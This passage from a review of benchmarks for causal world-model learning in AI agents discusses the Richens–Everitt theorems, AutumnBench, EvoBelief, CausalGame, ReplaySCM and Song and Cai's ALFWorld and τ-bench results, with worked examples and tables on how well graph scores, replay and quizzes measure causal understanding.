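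- **The decision must not affect the payoff through the environment.** Prediction tasks meet this condition, but tasks in which the agent controls the system don't. Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to them.
- **The system must not be finely tuned.** For example, a variable might change only the spread of Y and not its average. An agent that cares only about the average would then never need to know about that variable, which is why the theorem says "almost all".

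A single fixed prediction task covers far less than the required range. Even adding shifts to A, B and C wouldn't be enough if the agent could still see B and C, because 10 + 3B + C would remain the best prediction after every shift. But Richens and Everitt also count removing some of the agent's inputs as a change. Suppose the agent sees only that A = 2 and learns that someone has raised b by 1 from its average of 2, while c averages 3. The best prediction is B = 3 + 4 = 7, C = 3 + 7 = 10 and Y = 10 + 21 + 10 = 41. The agent can't work this out without knowing how A affects B and how B affects C.

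The theorem also means that predicting well from records doesn't guarantee robustness. To cope with changes to two related variables, an agent must know which one causes the other, and it often can't determine that from records alone.

The theorem shows that the agent has "learned" a causal model in the sense that its decisions contain the same information as one. It doesn't show that the agent can write the graph down, so an agent could pass every test of its decisions and still score badly on all-edge F1 if it reported the arrows poorly.

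Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that act on their environment and see its full state. If an agent can achieve many goals made up of several steps, its choices reveal the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The error is at most:

- √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

P is the true probability, n is the largest number of steps in a goal, and δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. When P = 0.5, a perfect agent (δ = 0) with goals of up to 51 steps reveals the probability to within 0.1. An agent with δ = 0.5 would need goals of up to 101 steps for the same precision.

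They also prove that even a perfect agent may reveal nothing about these probabilities if it pursues only immediate goals. Its choices show which action is best now, but not how likely that action is to succeed. CausaLab's final prediction is a similarly narrow task, which the agent can do perfectly without a model of the rest of the system.

### Exploring first, then facing a changed environment

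Several recent benchmarks test agents in a changed environment instead of requiring them to produce a graph. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces *AutumnBench*, in which an agent explores a small grid world without reward and decides when to stop. It then faces one of three tests: filling in a hidden part of a scene, noticing when one of the world's rules has changed, or planning a route to a target arrangement. The agent is told the type of test in advance, but not the details.

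This design avoids the reporting problems of a graph score because the agent doesn't have to write down what it has learned. Across 43 worlds and 129 problems, people did better than all five models on every type of test. But the human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt, so the comparison favours people. The models, which included Claude 4 Sonnet and o3, are also well behind current ones.

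The models' behaviour during exploration is more informative. People often reset the world and repeated similar actions, which is a good way to find out what an action does. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. When a test contradicted a rule a model had learned, the model often identified the contradiction but still used the old rule.

*EvoBelief* (2026) tests a similar weakness with a locked door and three keys, one of which is a decoy that matches the door's colour. The key that opens the door changes without warning after the 20th of 40 episodes. An agent that ran experiments on rules it was unsure of found the new key and returned to its earlier success rate. An agent that didn't run these experiments did no better than its starting assumptions allowed.

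Another option is to question the agent directly. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) quizzes agents about the environment after tasks, and takes the correct answers from the environment's data. A quiz could include questions such as "What happens to Y if a rises by 1?", which the agent can't answer from the target equation alone.

### Choosing a design and explaining it

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can find a good intervention and explain why it works. The agent designs drones by dividing protection among seven parts, such as the engine, wings and antenna. It can test up to 200 drones in at most ten batches, but sees the damage only on those that return. It then submits one design and a short report explaining the choice, and the simulator tests the design on 1,000 drones.

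The 14 scenarios contain traps for agents that rely on correlations. MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026), an explainer from the university that led the work, describes two. In one, a working antenna attracts the enemy, so protecting the antenna makes the drone less likely to survive. In the other, drones fail more often at low altitude, which makes stronger engines look useful. The real cause is electromagnetic interference, which is worse at low altitude and absent from the initial data.

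The best of the 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 68.0% survival, while the best possible designs achieve 78% to 85% depending on the scenario. A design that gave every part equal, high protection achieved 52.7% without any experiments. Three language-model judges scored the reports and gave credit for causal reasoning in only 5–7% of sessions. In the altitude scenarios, just two runs reached the top survival tier. Both found a good design by trial and error and scored zero for causal reasoning.

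Causal understanding seemed to help designs hold up in the final test. Among runs with 75–85% survival during exploration, those that met all three causal-reasoning criteria gained 3.0 percentage points in the final test, while the others lost 4.5. Some loss is expected when designs are chosen from small batches. In a batch of 20 drones, a design with a true survival rate of 70% will often score 80% by luck, and if an agent chooses it for that score, it will probably score lower in the final test. An agent that knows why a design works has another way to recognize a lucky result. But so few sessions received causal credit that the first group must be small, and better agents may have produced both better explanations and better designs.

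The judging adds more uncertainty. The three judges' average score had a reliability of 0.61 to 0.64 on the causal criteria, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 on the other criteria. Chen, Chen and colleagues reasonably attribute the lower figures mainly to 87–92% of sessions scoring zero, which leaves little variation to agree about. For a single judge, reliability on the causal criteria is only about 0.34 to 0.37. The scores are good enough to show that most reports lacked a causal explanation, but they are less reliable for identifying the few that had one, and the comparison of 3.0 and 4.5 points depends on identifying those few.

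They also checked the designs directly, without judges. In 74% of 504 antenna sessions, the agent tried no more than two values for at least one part. This is weak evidence of poor reasoning, because a controlled comparison requires holding some parts fixed. Stronger evidence is that in about 10% of sessions, the agent tried the right low level of antenna protection and then submitted a much higher one. An agent that understood why a weak antenna helps would have no reason to do this.

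Leaked scenario names also raised survival by an average of 18.5 points in the affected runs. Chen, Chen and colleagues closed the leak before collecting their main results.

### Running the agent's model under new interventions

A more direct test is to run a complete set of equations submitted by the agent. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) does this with systems of true-or-false variables. The model receives data from several interventions and writes a logical formula for each variable that has causes. In a step Batzoglou calls *replay*, a program then applies interventions the model hasn't seen, calculates the variables in causal order using the submitted formulas, and compares the results with those of the true system.

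The example system shows why replay tests the mechanism more directly than counting arrows:

| Submitted model | All-edge F1 | Change in Y if a rises by 1 | If b rises by 1 | If c rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True system | 1.00 | +8 | +4 | +1 |
| Only B→Y and C→Y | 0.67 | 0 | +3 | +1 |
| A→B reversed | 0.75 | 0 | +4 | +1 |
| True arrows, but B = b + 3A | 1.00 | +12 | +4 | +1 |
| True arrows, plus A→Y with a coefficient of 0 | 0.89 | +8 | +4 | +1 |

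F1 penalizes the harmless extra arrow but not the wrong coefficient in B = b + 3A, while replay does the reverse. The agent that knows only the target equation also fails replay, as long as the program calculates B and C from the submitted equations, but it would pass if the program supplied their true values.

On 250 problems in which GPT-5.4 wasn't given the causal order of the variables, its average F1 for parents was 0.891, but it found the exact parents of every variable in only 28% of problems. It found the exact parents of any one variable about 74% of the time, but a mistake on a single variable makes the whole graph wrong.

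The replay results show how often this mattered:

| GPT-5.4's submissions, causal order hidden | Number out of 250 |
|---|---|
| Reproduced all the data it was given | 157 |
| Also reproduced every unseen intervention | 73 |
| Did both with exactly the right parents | 54 |

Eighty-four submissions fitted all the evidence and then failed on a new intervention. Another 19 passed every test despite having at least one wrong set of parents. Replay covers only the interventions the evaluators choose, so a wrong graph can pass if none of those interventions exposes the mistake.

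Some of the 84 failures occurred because the evidence didn't determine the answer. A search program that found formulas fitting the given data in 90% of the problems passed every unseen test in only 54%. Batzoglou therefore added data to 100 of the systems until no known alternative still fitted. With this evidence, every language-model answer that fitted the given data also passed the unseen tests. In the remaining failures, the models hadn't found formulas that fitted the given data.

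ReplaySCM is narrower than CausaLab in other respects. The models it tests see every variable, receive all their data at the start, and answer once without tools, so the results don't show how well an agent would choose interventions or check its formulas by running them.

### Giving the agent the true structure

If an agent fails because it lacks the causal graph, supplying the graph should help, and in some tasks it does. Batzoglou gave LLMs a valid causal model and asked them to write a different one that fitted the same data and to propose an intervention that would distinguish the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 95% of these problems when the causal order was hidden. When it had to infer a model of the same systems from the data, it found one that fitted in only 11% of cases.

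Song and Cai found much less benefit from the true causal structure in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as finding and moving objects. Agents given this structure completed 42.5% of 134 tasks, compared with 41.8% for agents with no model of the environment, a difference of one task. Household tasks may depend mostly on facts a language model has already learned, such as the need to open a closed drawer before taking something out. Song and Cai's full method, which also uses causal predictions to check and revise actions, completed 49.6% of tasks.

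The true structure helped more in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test where the agent has to use a company's software correctly. It raised success from 38.1% to 52.4% on retail tasks and from 18.2% to 23.8% on airline tasks, but a model trained on ordinary sequences of events did better on the airline tasks, at 33.3%. Song and Cai describe results without confidence intervals as diagnostic comparisons. The retail percentages match 8 and 11 successes out of 21, so the samples may have been very small.

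In another τ-bench comparison, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate of agents with the true structure from 45% to 75%, without changing the structure. These percentages could also come from a small sample, perhaps 20 tasks. But if the effect is real, many of the agents' failures occurred because they didn't use the correct graph they had. With only a planning test, those failures would have looked like a lack of causal knowledge.
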